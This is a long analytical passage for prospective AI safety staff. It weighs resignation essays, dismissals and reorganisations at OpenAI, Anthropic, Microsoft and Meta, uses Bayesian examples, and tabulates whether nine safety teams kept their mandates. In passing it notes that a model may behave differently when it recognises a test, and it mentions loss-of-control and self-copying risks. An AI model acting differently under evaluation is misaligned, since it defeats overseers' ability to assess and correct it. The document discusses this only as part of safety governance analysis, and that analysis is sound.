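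The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating results, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. This does not guarantee that a model is safe, and people can disagree about how much reduction is enough. The accompanying code of practice is more specific in places, so a testing manager offered one week for testing can cite its guideline of 20 business days.

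Researchers disagree about whether vague laws help staff inside companies. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on Waldman's work on privacy law, which found that companies used vague wording to define compliance for themselves. Regulators and judges then began to accept the existence of policies and procedures as evidence that a company was obeying the law, which is decoupling with the government's approval. To prevent this, Ahlawat and colleagues want specific standards and real penalties.

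Rakova and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Bamberger and Mulligan's earlier study of corporate privacy. Because companies were unsure what the law required, they relied on their privacy experts' judgment, which gave those experts more independence and power. A precise rule might have reduced their job to checking that the company met it.

The two findings are compatible if a vague law gives power to whoever interprets it inside the company. A safety manager gains influence if executives ask them what a duty to follow the framework means in a difficult case. The manager gains much less if the legal department answers that question alone and looks for the least demanding reading. At OpenAI, where the legal department determines which framework updates are required, a policy or framework manager would need a good relationship with the lawyers.

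The California and New York laws also help some safety staff much more than others. California's framework requirement concerns catastrophic risks, so it gives more influence to someone who works on biological weapons or loss of control. It does little for a colleague who reviews emotionally absorbing chatbots, and the companies' own frameworks don't help much either. Unless another law covers that harm, the colleague has to show that making a chatbot so absorbing is bad for the product, or wait for press coverage.

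## Accounts from departing staff

People who have recently left OpenAI or Anthropic can describe the jobs there as they are now, unlike the ethics staff in the older interviews. Several of them spoke out in autumn 2026. Candidates can easily misread what they wrote, because someone who resigns in protest usually wants to publicize what the company is doing wrong rather than explain how much one job there can change.

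### What makes an account informative

Former employees know most about decisions they took part in. A launch reviewer who was in the meeting can report who objected and what happened next, while a colleague from another department can mostly describe the mood. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, could not speak to the reasons for all of the company's safety resignations that year. He suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AI as capable as people and was not ready for it. His account is therefore much stronger evidence of his own reasons than of theirs.

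Accounts of specific events are more useful than general verdicts. A claim that leaders don't care about safety is nearly impossible to check. But if a former tester says that the head of product cancelled the second week of tests on a particular model in March, several other people know whether this is true and could publicly correct the tester if it isn't.

Two accounts that agree are stronger evidence than one only if neither speaker got the story from the other. Ten former employees who all cite the same news story add very little to it. Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power is credible partly because several other people with direct knowledge told a reporter the same thing.

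A statement is also more credible if the speaker had a reason not to make it, such as when a critic praises former colleagues, a shareholder says something that could lower the share price, or a manager admits that their own team's work was poor.

The company's reply can also be informative, especially if it disputes a particular fact. A company that doesn't address an accusation has not necessarily conceded it, because lawyers often advise companies not to discuss former employees.

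### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 credits him with leading the drafting, but "helped" is the safer description for judging how much of the framework was his work.

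Robinson had a non-research safety job. He led the people who explained to the public what each model did and what its risks might be. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall describes him as neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Robinson's essay is therefore unusually relevant to someone considering a job in safety reporting or framework management.

Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argues that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. His examples include the Hugging Face break-in and the September incident with the outside chatbot. If a future failure is irreversible, the company may not get another chance to learn from its mistakes. Robinson wants AI companies to work more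 like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. He also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much more capable models, because there is still no complete definition of alignment and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Robinson thinks the root of the problem is culture, which specific rules and new laws do not address. In his view, Silicon Valley has succeeded through extreme self-confidence, but dangerous technology calls for humility. Сизов points out that much of the reporting on OpenAI has been about whether colleagues trust Sam Altman, whereas Robinson describes a fault of the whole industry. Robinson is not against regulation, and Marshall, who watched a later interview with him, understood him to be arguing that it is necessary.

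This argument is uncomfortable for anyone applying to manage a safety framework, because Robinson helped write one. It goes further than a complaint about decoupling, since it could be correct even if everyone at OpenAI followed every rule in the framework. People in a hurry can complete each required step without thinking hard about any of them.

#### How well the account holds up

Robinson was closely involved in producing the safety reports. The person who oversees such a report is well placed to see which tests finished late, which claims lacked evidence and how long contributors had to check them. His account is therefore strong evidence that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care. But he may not have learned from his job why company leaders approved a launch.

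Many of his examples were already public, so an outsider could have used them. His most informative first-hand claim, reported by 爱范儿, is that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. OpenAI could weaken this claim by naming a few such people, though he might not have met them. If he is right, many of his colleagues had probably never worked where safety staff routinely stop work, and they might be slower to accept such stoppages.

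In his warning about losing control of AI, he quotes Paul Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's board, so a candidate who has read both should not count them as two separate warnings.

Robinson also says things that a purely resentful employee would probably leave out. He describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices. His criticism also reflects on his own record, because he was in charge of the safety reports during the sprint he complains about. J. Nathan Matias, who knows him, vouched for his wisdom and principles in a social media post. Matias (2026) took the resignation to mean that Robinson had found the problem "too endemic to solve from the inside". Matias's comments are useful as a character reference, but they add no evidence about what happened at OpenAI.

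Marshall thought Robinson might be a reliable narrator because he did not come from Silicon Valley or from the circles that have long warned of human extinction. Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the pessimists, and left unable to dismiss the pessimists' arguments. His change of mind is more persuasive than a belief he already held would have been. But Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there, for instance about what "intelligence" means. Former staff may be too ready to believe what their colleagues believed about the power of the technology, although people usually worry that they are too hostile to their old employer.

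#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Reuters that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, and its second pause in training had ended two days before the essay. These events are evidence against any claim that the company never slows down.

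*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures are sensible but do little to rebut Robinson, because a company that releases systems, finds problems and then strengthens its safeguards would be expected to announce this kind of improvement after a bad summer. Neither statement addresses the shortage of people from other dangerous industries, or whether staff have enough time to prepare a safety report.

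#### The job and the company

Robinson's resignation is evidence that he thought OpenAI was not careful enough. It is much weaker evidence that his job had no leverage, because leverage is how much a person changes the company's level of care, and people usually resign because that level is still too low. Suppose someone could score a company's care from 0 to 10. An employee might raise the score from 3 to 5, a great achievement, and then leave because they think anything below 8 is reckless. Another might change nothing at a company that scores 8 and stay for years.

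爱范儿's long summary of the essay mentions no launch that Robinson tried to delay and no recommendation that leaders rejected. A candidate would need to know about such events to estimate how much someone in the job could change. But his complaint about the pace of launches suggests that someone in a similar post will have to work quickly and may struggle to reopen a weak claim.

The best evidence that the job had some leverage is the framework's commitment to pause development at the critical threshold, which OpenAI acted on in August. If Robinson shaped that commitment, he may have influenced one of the company's most expensive safety decisions of the year without taking part in it. But someone else may have written that part or insisted on keeping it, and another drafter might have produced the same sentence. A person can also do work that later constrains a company and still conclude that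 the company is too careless to stay at.

Robinson's complaint about culture is also too broad to help much in choosing between employers. If the trouble lies with Silicon Valley as a whole, a candidate will find it at OpenAI's competitors too. The complaint might be a reason to work for a regulator or an outside testing organisation, or to look for a company that has hired people from aviation or nuclear power.

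### Who writes and who stays silent

Satisfied employees seldom publish essays about their jobs. A newspaper is unlikely to print an article by a launch reviewer who got two safeguards added last spring and plans to stay, and the reviewer's employer might not allow it. The public record therefore overrepresents angry departures relative to ordinary work.

Non-disparagement agreements can also keep critics quiet. The ones OpenAI used until May 2024 were especially misleading because people who signed them could not reveal that the agreements existed. A candidate who heard no criticism from former staff in 2023 could not tell whether they had none or had promised not to share it. Friendly farewell messages from that period are weak evidence for the same reason.

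Robinson left more than two years after OpenAI ended the practice, but ordinary confidentiality duties can still prevent former staff from describing the most useful things, such as what a test found or who overruled whom. This may partly explain why their public criticism tends to be about culture, since they can call a company reckless without revealing secrets but often cannot publish the memo that would prove it.

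Departing staff who still own shares in a company that is preparing to go public also have a financial reason for caution, because damaging its reputation could lose them money. Many online commentators drew the opposite conclusion from Robinson's essay. 爱范儿 reports that some suspected he had waited until he was rich before acting on his conscience. One proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company on moral grounds should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. A defender replied that people without money do not dare to tell the truth, and that having enough money to speak out does not make a person wrong.

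The defender has the better argument about whether to believe an individual critic, because wealth makes it financially easier to speak but gives nobody a reason to invent a complaint. The sceptics are still right that money affects who speaks. If only people with valuable shares can afford to criticise a company, the public will hear more from early and senior employees than from a policy manager hired last year, whose job may carry much less influence. Disclosure would be mainly useful for showing whether the critic still stands to lose anything.

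Departing staff have their own interests too. Someone who spent years at a company they now call dangerous may want to explain why they joined and why they did not leave earlier. "I tried, but nobody could have changed it" is a comforting explanation, and it makes the job sound less influential than it was. Someone who moves to a campaign group or starts a newsletter may benefit from attention. These motives don't make an account false, but they are good reasons to give more weight to the events it describes than to the lessons the speaker draws from them.

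### How far one criticism should change a candidate's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds:

> new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the role is weak ÷ chance of the evidence if the role is strong)

Suppose a candidate thinks a role is equally likely to be weak, meaning that it changes few decisions, or strong. The candidate then reads a public criticism by someone who used to hold the role. If such a criticism is three times as likely when the role is weak as when it is strong, the odds that the role is weak go from even to 3 to 1, and the chance rises from 50% to 75%. If selection effects make the criticism only 1.5 times as likely when the role is weak, the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the chance rises to 60%.

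A simple example shows how the ratio could fall that far. Suppose 30% of people who leave a weak role criticise it in public, compared with 10% of people who leave a strong one. For a single leaver chosen at random, the ratio is 3. But candidates hear about the leaver who wrote an essay, not one chosen at random. If ten people have left and each decides independently whether to speak, the chance that at least one criticises the role is about 97% if it is weak and 65% if it is strong, which gives a ratio of about 1.5.

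The candidate would learn much more by finding out how many people left and how many of them complained:

| What the candidate knows | Ratio | Chance the role is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A leaver chosen at random criticised the role | 3 | 75% |
| At least one of ten leavers criticised it | 1.5 | 60% |
| Exactly one of ten criticised it | 0.31 | 24% |
| Exactly three of ten criticised it | 4.6 | 82% |

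The role in the third row is probably strong despite the one critical essay, if the other nine people who left were free to speak and chose not to. A weak role would usually have produced more critics.

Agreements like OpenAI's old ones undo that reassurance. Suppose they silence two out of every three people who would otherwise have spoken, whether the role is weak or strong. Then 10% of those who leave a weak role criticise it, and about 3% of those who leave a strong one. A randomly chosen leaver is still three times as likely to criticise a weak role as a strong one, but the silence of the other nine is much weaker evidence that the role is strong. If exactly one of the ten speaks, the chance that the role is weak is 61%, compared with 24% when everyone was free to talk. A candidate therefore needs to know what leavers had to sign before treating their silence as reassuring.

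These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They also assume that the criticism is about the role. Robinson's was mostly about the company, and a person with his views on AI risk might well have written the same essay after leaving a job with considerable influence. A ratio of 1.5 therefore probably overstates how strongly his essay suggests that his job had little influence. The essay is much stronger evidence that OpenAI prepares its launches in a hurry, because he saw that himself.

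### Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, apparently on friendly terms. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he had worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person. He expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he could publish more freely and be more independent. He said OpenAI had offered to support his work. The company disbanded his team and moved its members to other departments.

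Brundage's explanation is more useful to a candidate than most resignation statements because he compared what he could achieve inside the company and outside it. He did not say the job was useless. Someone who wants to influence governments through published research might reasonably reach the same conclusion, but improving launch reports would require staying in a company.

Kokotajlo's account from the same year supports the point about publishing. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. The two men worked on related subjects at the same company and may have discussed this, so their accounts are not fully independent. But if Kokotajlo was right, some non-research staff had real influence. Someone who took a public policy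 job at OpenAI in 2024 might have had a lot of influence over what the company published, but perhaps not in the direction they wanted.

In March 2025 Brundage dropped his friendly tone and accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history in a post about its approach to safety. He argued that the post subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The post is public, so this criticism is easy to check. It matters a great deal to launch reviewers because an unfinished test counts in favour of release if they have to prove that a model is dangerous, but against release if the product team has to prove that it is safe.

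Brundage and Robinson left the policy and documentation side of OpenAI two years apart, and both came to criticise how the company uses iterative deployment. Their agreement makes it less likely that either was only airing a personal grievance. But both were interpreting a policy that OpenAI discusses openly, so their agreement adds little to what a careful outsider could have worked out.

### Jacob Coxon

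Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Because he criticised both, his resignation does little to help a candidate choose between them. He was also a researcher, and his warning concerned the danger of the technology and the companies' behaviour, not the authority of their policy or safeguards staff.

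Coxon's prediction was similar to that of Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. The News International comments that such predictions are impossible to test. They can still be well reasoned and may persuade a candidate. A candidate who accepts Coxon's estimate knows why safety work matters, but still has to find out whether a particular job contributes to it.

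Coxon may have had more influence by leaving than many employees have by staying. Сизов credits Coxon's comments with starting a wider debate, during which Dario Amodei set out a plan for developing AI more cautiously. TechCrunch published its stories on the resignation and the plan three days apart, but Anthropic could have been working on the plan already, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignation prompted it. If the resignation helped, others may find its effect hard to repeat. By October, according to 爱范儿, readers were complaining that such resignation letters appeared every two weeks. Robinson himself acknowledged that announcing a resignation over safety had become something of a cliché.

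### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 2 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted ways with them because they broke its rules on access to sensitive information. It said an investigation had confirmed that they handled such information outside established procedures and damaged the trust the work requires.

OpenAI's statement did not identify the information, which makes the dismissals very hard to judge. Passing a training method to a competitor would be a serious breach at any company. Showing an alarming test result to an outside safety expert might also break the rules, but many people would see it differently. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, raised this objection, arguing that the type of information was crucial to whether such a drastic step was justified. He accepted that the company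 has a legitimate interest in secrecy and did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets as they liked, which makes his criticism more credible than a blanket defence of the three would have been.

Robinson's essay appeared the next day, so some readers may connect the two events. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered his resignation, reported no link. Without one, readers should not treat the dismissals as support for his argument, or his argument as evidence that the company treated the three unfairly.

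The case's main effect on a candidate may be that other sources say less, though it has little to do with how much authority safety staff have over launches. Employees who don't know what the three disclosed can't be sure what would get them into the same trouble, and may decide not to tell an applicant how a launch decision went. Current staff who avoid the subject may therefore be protecting their jobs rather than hiding a bad experience.

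### Staff who stayed

People still in these jobs can correct some of the bias in public resignations, particularly when a researcher approaches them and promises anonymity. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, for example, described successes but also complained at length about what they could not change, which makes the successes easier to believe.

Named employees who speak for their company are less free in what they can say. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained why GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its safety tests, and the cancelled release supports her account. But an employee in her position could hardly have given a newspaper a similar interview about a model that OpenAI had released over her objections, so favourable accounts from current staff come mostly from cases that went well.

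Those who stay also have a reason to overrate their influence, as some who leave have a reason to underrate theirs. Few people want to believe they spent years writing memos that nobody acted on. An employee who sincerely says "leadership really listens to us" may be describing an executive who agreed with the team from the start.

Christiano doesn't fit the usual division between leavers and stayers, because he left OpenAI and later came back as a director. He evidently thought he could reduce the risk from inside, and he gave up some of his independence to try. A person's decision to return is better evidence of what they believe than a kind farewell message. But it is much weaker evidence about the prospects of a program manager, who would join without a seat on the committee that oversees launches.

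A candidate can ask someone still in the job about a decision that went against them. An employee who describes a launch they changed and one they failed to change, with the reasons for each, gives a more useful account than most of the resignation letters.

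## How often roles matched what was advertised

A former employee can usually describe only the job they held. To learn how often safety jobs turn out as advertised, someone would have to record what companies promised for a large number of new jobs, then check a few years later what the people in them could do. The interview studies of AI ethics staff covered people's work at one point in time and did not compare their answers with what the employer had announced. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half its staff focused on long-term risks, but this does not show whether the remaining staff lost influence, since a team can shrink while its remaining members gain influence.

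The comparison below is much rougher. It covers nine teams and posts, at four companies, whose creation and later history both became public. A team or post is rated "more" than advertised if it later gained decision rights or responsibility for more work, and "less" if the company closed it, broke it up or took away part of its job. "As advertised" requires evidence that the job continued much as the company had described it, and "unclear" covers everything else. Some of these judgments are debatable, and with only nine cases, each one noticeably affects the totals.

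### Microsoft and Meta

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, current and former employees said this left nobody dedicated to tying the company's AI principles closely to product design. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. According to Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, Microsoft first dispersed the team across the company and later eliminated it, largely because of pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer, reportedly to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work", according to Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, but the team's role had shrunk from what it originally was.

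Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules and principles for the company's AI work, but laid off the team that helped product teams apply them. A policy writer in the office could therefore have kept the same duties in 2023 and still lost influence, because fewer colleagues were left to turn rules into product changes. The office was active at the time of the layoffs, but that evidence is old, so its current position is unclear.

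Meta has closed two such teams. Vice president Margaret Stewart set up the first, Responsible Innovation, in 2018 to help product teams find problems early. The team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, when Meta disbanded it in September 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta planned to move most of them to other jobs but did not guarantee everyone a place. The company said it remained committed to the team's objectives.

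The second was the Responsible AI team, which dates from 2019 according to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, Meta said it would "continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" and described its work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Later that month, The Information reported that Meta had split the team up. Most members went to the generative AI department and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Whoever drafted the summit statement may not have known about the split. An applicant who read it that month would have had up-to-date evidence of the company's support, but it would have been no help in judging whether the team would last.

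### Two short-lived teams at OpenAI

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. Brundage wrote at the time that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, so in his view the team closed before the job it was named for was done.

OpenAI had announced its Mission Alignment team a month earlier, on 25 September 2024. Sam Altman asked the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, to work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for its mission. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became chief futurist and left that post within months.

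By then OpenAI was describing the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. That is a much smaller job than getting the culture right. Someone who joined in 2024 hoping to influence decisions would have found, about 16 months later, that the company saw the work as closer to communications. OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work in other roles.

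### The head of preparedness

OpenAI's head of preparedness is the post with the longest public history. It is partly a research job, since the holder leads the design of tests for dangerous capabilities, but those tests are meant to inform launch decisions.

OpenAI created the post in October 2023 and gave it to Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI said the new team would "tightly connect" capability assessments, evaluations and internal attempts to break its models. The team would help to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks" in four areas: persuasion aimed at individuals, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt. It would also write what became the Preparedness Framework, a policy that set up "a governance structure for accountability and oversight".

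In a December talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) explained how this was supposed to work. Safety Systems dealt with people exploiting the company's current products, Superalignment with AI that might itself turn harmful, and Preparedness with how much damage bad actors could do as models improved. The framework would set baselines for stopping a model's deployment or development. Madry's team would be the "technical muscle", reporting monthly to company leaders and to a new advisory group drawn from across the company, including the product side. The group would then make recommendations. So even at the start, the head of preparedness had no authority to stop a launch alone. The role's influence came from regular access to leaders and from writing the rules.

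That access grew in May 2024, when Madry became one of the original members of the board's Safety and Security Committee. But in July OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning, less than a week before a group of senators wrote to the company about safety, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Altman called the new work a "very important research project" in a post quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). The company told staff that Madry would have a bigger role in research, but Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

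Madry's departure was bad for the post, although he may have been glad to go and OpenAI said he would still work on safety. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, much of the influence was Madry's own, and a successor with the same title would not automatically have it.

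His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stayed about eight months. In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team building healthcare products, because he missed writing code. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that OpenAI had meanwhile given all safety governance to the Safety Advisory Group and shared the technical work on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards among several teams. Candela's departure seems to have been voluntary, so it is weak evidence that leaders wanted less from the job. The reorganisation is stronger evidence, because it removed the governance role that OpenAI had announced in 2023.

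The post then appears to have been vacant for about ten months. OpenAI advertised it in December 2025, and Fortune reported Altman's warning that it would be "a stressful job". OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing offered the chance to "own OpenAI's preparedness strategy end-to-end" with a "small, high-impact team". The duties included building tests and threat models, overseeing safeguards, refining the framework and making sure results "directly inform launch decisions".

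This job differed from the 2023 one in two ways, although it sounds similar. The advert now listed governance among the groups the new head would work with, and the post belonged to Safety Systems, which Madry had described as a separate team alongside his own. An applicant who compared the advert with his talk could have seen that the job had moved down the organisation, even though "end-to-end" suggests the opposite.

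In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro held the job for about six months.

#### What OpenAI disputes

OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July. It told Engadget that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget apologised for its original story and said the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

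The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not dispute dividing the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is mostly over whether several subject leaders under the head of safety still count as one team. This matters little for the role of head of preparedness, because in both accounts the person who held it no longer does.

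CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He has a point, since specialists who work next to model developers hear about plans earlier. The drawback, as Constantin sees it, is that no single team has the whole picture. A model's cybersecurity skills and its ability to improve itself might each be slightly worrying alone but much more worrying together. The job of putting those results together now falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety department, or to the Safety Advisory Group.

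Between October 2023 and July 2026 the post had three holders, who stayed about nine, eight and six months, and it was empty for ten months in between. Anyone on the team throughout would have worked under all three. The gap and the first two departures, all visible before the 2025 advert appeared, would have been a better guide to the job's future than anything in the advert. Unless the company has given the title to someone else, nobody can currently use the post's right to propose changes to the governance framework.

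### Posts that gained power

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gained much of what the head of preparedness lost. In his 2023 talk, Madry described it as a planned committee that would make recommendations. By April 2025 it was in charge of all safety governance, under Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was handling "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. Under the framework, the group only recommends safeguards, which is a smaller role than the spokesperson described but still larger than the one in Madry's talk.

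Agarwal's own gain may have been temporary, because the group's leadership rotates every year. Rotation gives leaders less reason to protect their position, and it keeps the group from depending on one person's standing the way preparedness apparently did under Madry. But a new chair may need several months of a one-year term to learn which executives keep their promises.

Mia Glaese, a research executive, also gained authority in July 2026, when the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that OpenAI's safety teams would report to her. Her title became vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left, and Jain took over as interim head.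 Whether safety also gained authority depends on what Glaese does when research and safety conflict, and a single manager can settle such a conflict without anyone else hearing about it. The count excludes her post because it is too new and too much of a research job.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the clearest increase in written power, but its trustees are not employees, so this is little help to job applicants. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Anthropic has kept since 2023, is closer to the jobs discussed here. The officer may have lost a useful argument when the company dropped its promise to pause, or may have gained discretion because more now depends on judgment. This case is unclear because the public documents fit both possibilities.

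### The count

| Team or post | Announced job | Start | Later changes | Same job after two years? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ethics and Society | Tie AI principles to product design (employees' description) | By 2020 | Dispersed, then closed in March 2023 | Unclear | Less |
| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI | Write rules and principles for AI | Before March 2023 | Active in March 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
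| Meta Responsible Innovation | Help product teams find problems early | 2018 | Broken up in September 2022 | Yes | Less |
| Meta Responsible AI | Work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency | 2019 | Broken up in November 2023 | Yes | Less |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Prepare for artificial general intelligence | Before October 2024 | Closed in October 2024 | Unclear | Less |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Get "all pieces (and culture) right" | September 2024 | Closed in early 2026 | No | Less |
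| OpenAI head of preparedness | Lead work on catastrophic risks and write the policy for them | October 2023 | Governance role removed in 2025; work divided by subject in 2026 | No | Less |
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards | Planned in December 2023 | Took over safety governance in 2025 | Yes | More |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Take responsibility for the scaling policy | 2023 | Post kept; promise to pause dropped in February 2026 | Yes | Unclear |

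Four of the nine safety teams still had roughly the same mandate, or a bigger one, two years after they started. Two did not, and three are unclear, mostly because their starting dates are uncertain. The share that kept their mandate is 78% if all three unclear teams did, 44% if none did, and 67% if we leave them out. A reader could therefore use the same table to argue that most safety teams keep their mandate or that most do not.

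The results in the final column are much worse. In one case the company delivered more than it had announced, in six it delivered less, and two are unclear, so between one and three of the nine turned out at least as well as advertised. Both Meta teams matched what was advertised at two years but fell short later. Someone who joined either team at its founding and planned to stay two years might have been satisfied, but most people join later, and someone hired into Meta's Responsible AI team in its fourth year would have fared much worse.

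Some choices behind the table affect the result. Counting OpenAI's preparedness team instead of its head would change one "less" to "unclear". Adding OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was left out because it did research, would add another failure. The Safety Advisory Group is a committee whose members serve part-time, and without it the table would contain no case of "more". Its gain in 2025 came from the same reorganisation that took the governance role away from the head of preparedness, so the two rows partly reflect the same event.

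In the table, the bodies that lasted either write the company's rules or have a named place in them, while the teams that closed mostly studied problems, advised colleagues or encouraged good habits. A company can reassign an adviser quickly, but it has to change its published policy to abolish an officer the policy requires, and people outside may notice. OpenAI's head of preparedness is a partial exception, since the company divided the post's work even though its governance framework mentions the post. A post that survives because a document requires it may still have no effect on launches, which is how decoupling usually looks from outside.

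### Why this is not a failure rate

Reporters and companies chose which cases to write about, so these nine may not be representative. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI companies have created 50 safety teams and 15 of them (30%) lost the mandate they were promised. If the press covers 12 of those 15 but only seven of the 35 that kept theirs, then 12 of the 19 publicly known teams (63%) will be ones that lost their mandate. For the same reason, Google DeepMind's absence from the table is no evidence of how its posts have turned out.

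Bad outcomes can stay hidden too. OpenAI did not publicly announce Madry's removal or Candela's, and outsiders learned of the second from a LinkedIn profile three weeks late. Closing a team is hard to conceal, but a company can cut a team's access to launch meetings without any change that outsiders would see. Even staff may not know whether the company kept its commitments, as one former OpenAI employee told Obsolete: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Press coverage will not settle these cases if insiders could not classify them with confidence.

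A closed team's work may also continue elsewhere. Meta's spokesman, Jon Carvill, said the former Responsible AI staff would keep supporting responsible development across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. OpenAI said much the same about Mission Alignment and preparedness. These assurances could be true, but they are nearly uninformative because a company would give them whether the work was continuing or slowly ending. A fairness specialist who moves into a generative AI department might gain early access to plans but lose some independence. The table codes both Meta teams as "less" because the teams lost their mandate, but some of their former members may have gained influence.

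The Microsoft and Meta cases are also several years old. They predate the companies' current published safety frameworks and the laws in California and New York, so they are better evidence of how a large technology company behaves when its priorities change than of what a new employee would find there now.

### Commercial jobs at the same company

Short-lived safety posts would be less alarming if every senior post at these companies were equally unstable, and at OpenAI in 2026 many were. The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left less than a year after starting, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, announced the same week that he was leaving, and the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist were leaving too. Axios attributed the changes mainly to strategy, as Brockman tried to build a leadership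 team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. OpenAI had also closed its video app, Sora, after Altman told employees to cut back on "side quests".

On this view, the preparedness post changed partly because the company reorganises everything, so a candidate has less reason to conclude that its leaders dislike safety work in particular. This is only slightly reassuring, since the person in the job has to cope with the new manager and new duties whatever the motive.

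OpenAI named Dali Rajic to succeed Dresser straight away. But after Candela left, it spread the preparedness work across several teams and apparently went ten months without a head of preparedness, and after Scandinaro left, it divided the work by subject. Two posts are far too few to prove that OpenAI values revenue more than preparedness, and there may have been good candidates for one job and none for the other. But a company that depends on a post will usually fill it quickly and leave its powers intact, and outsiders can often check whether it has done so from announcements and old job adverts.

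## Finding out before accepting an offer

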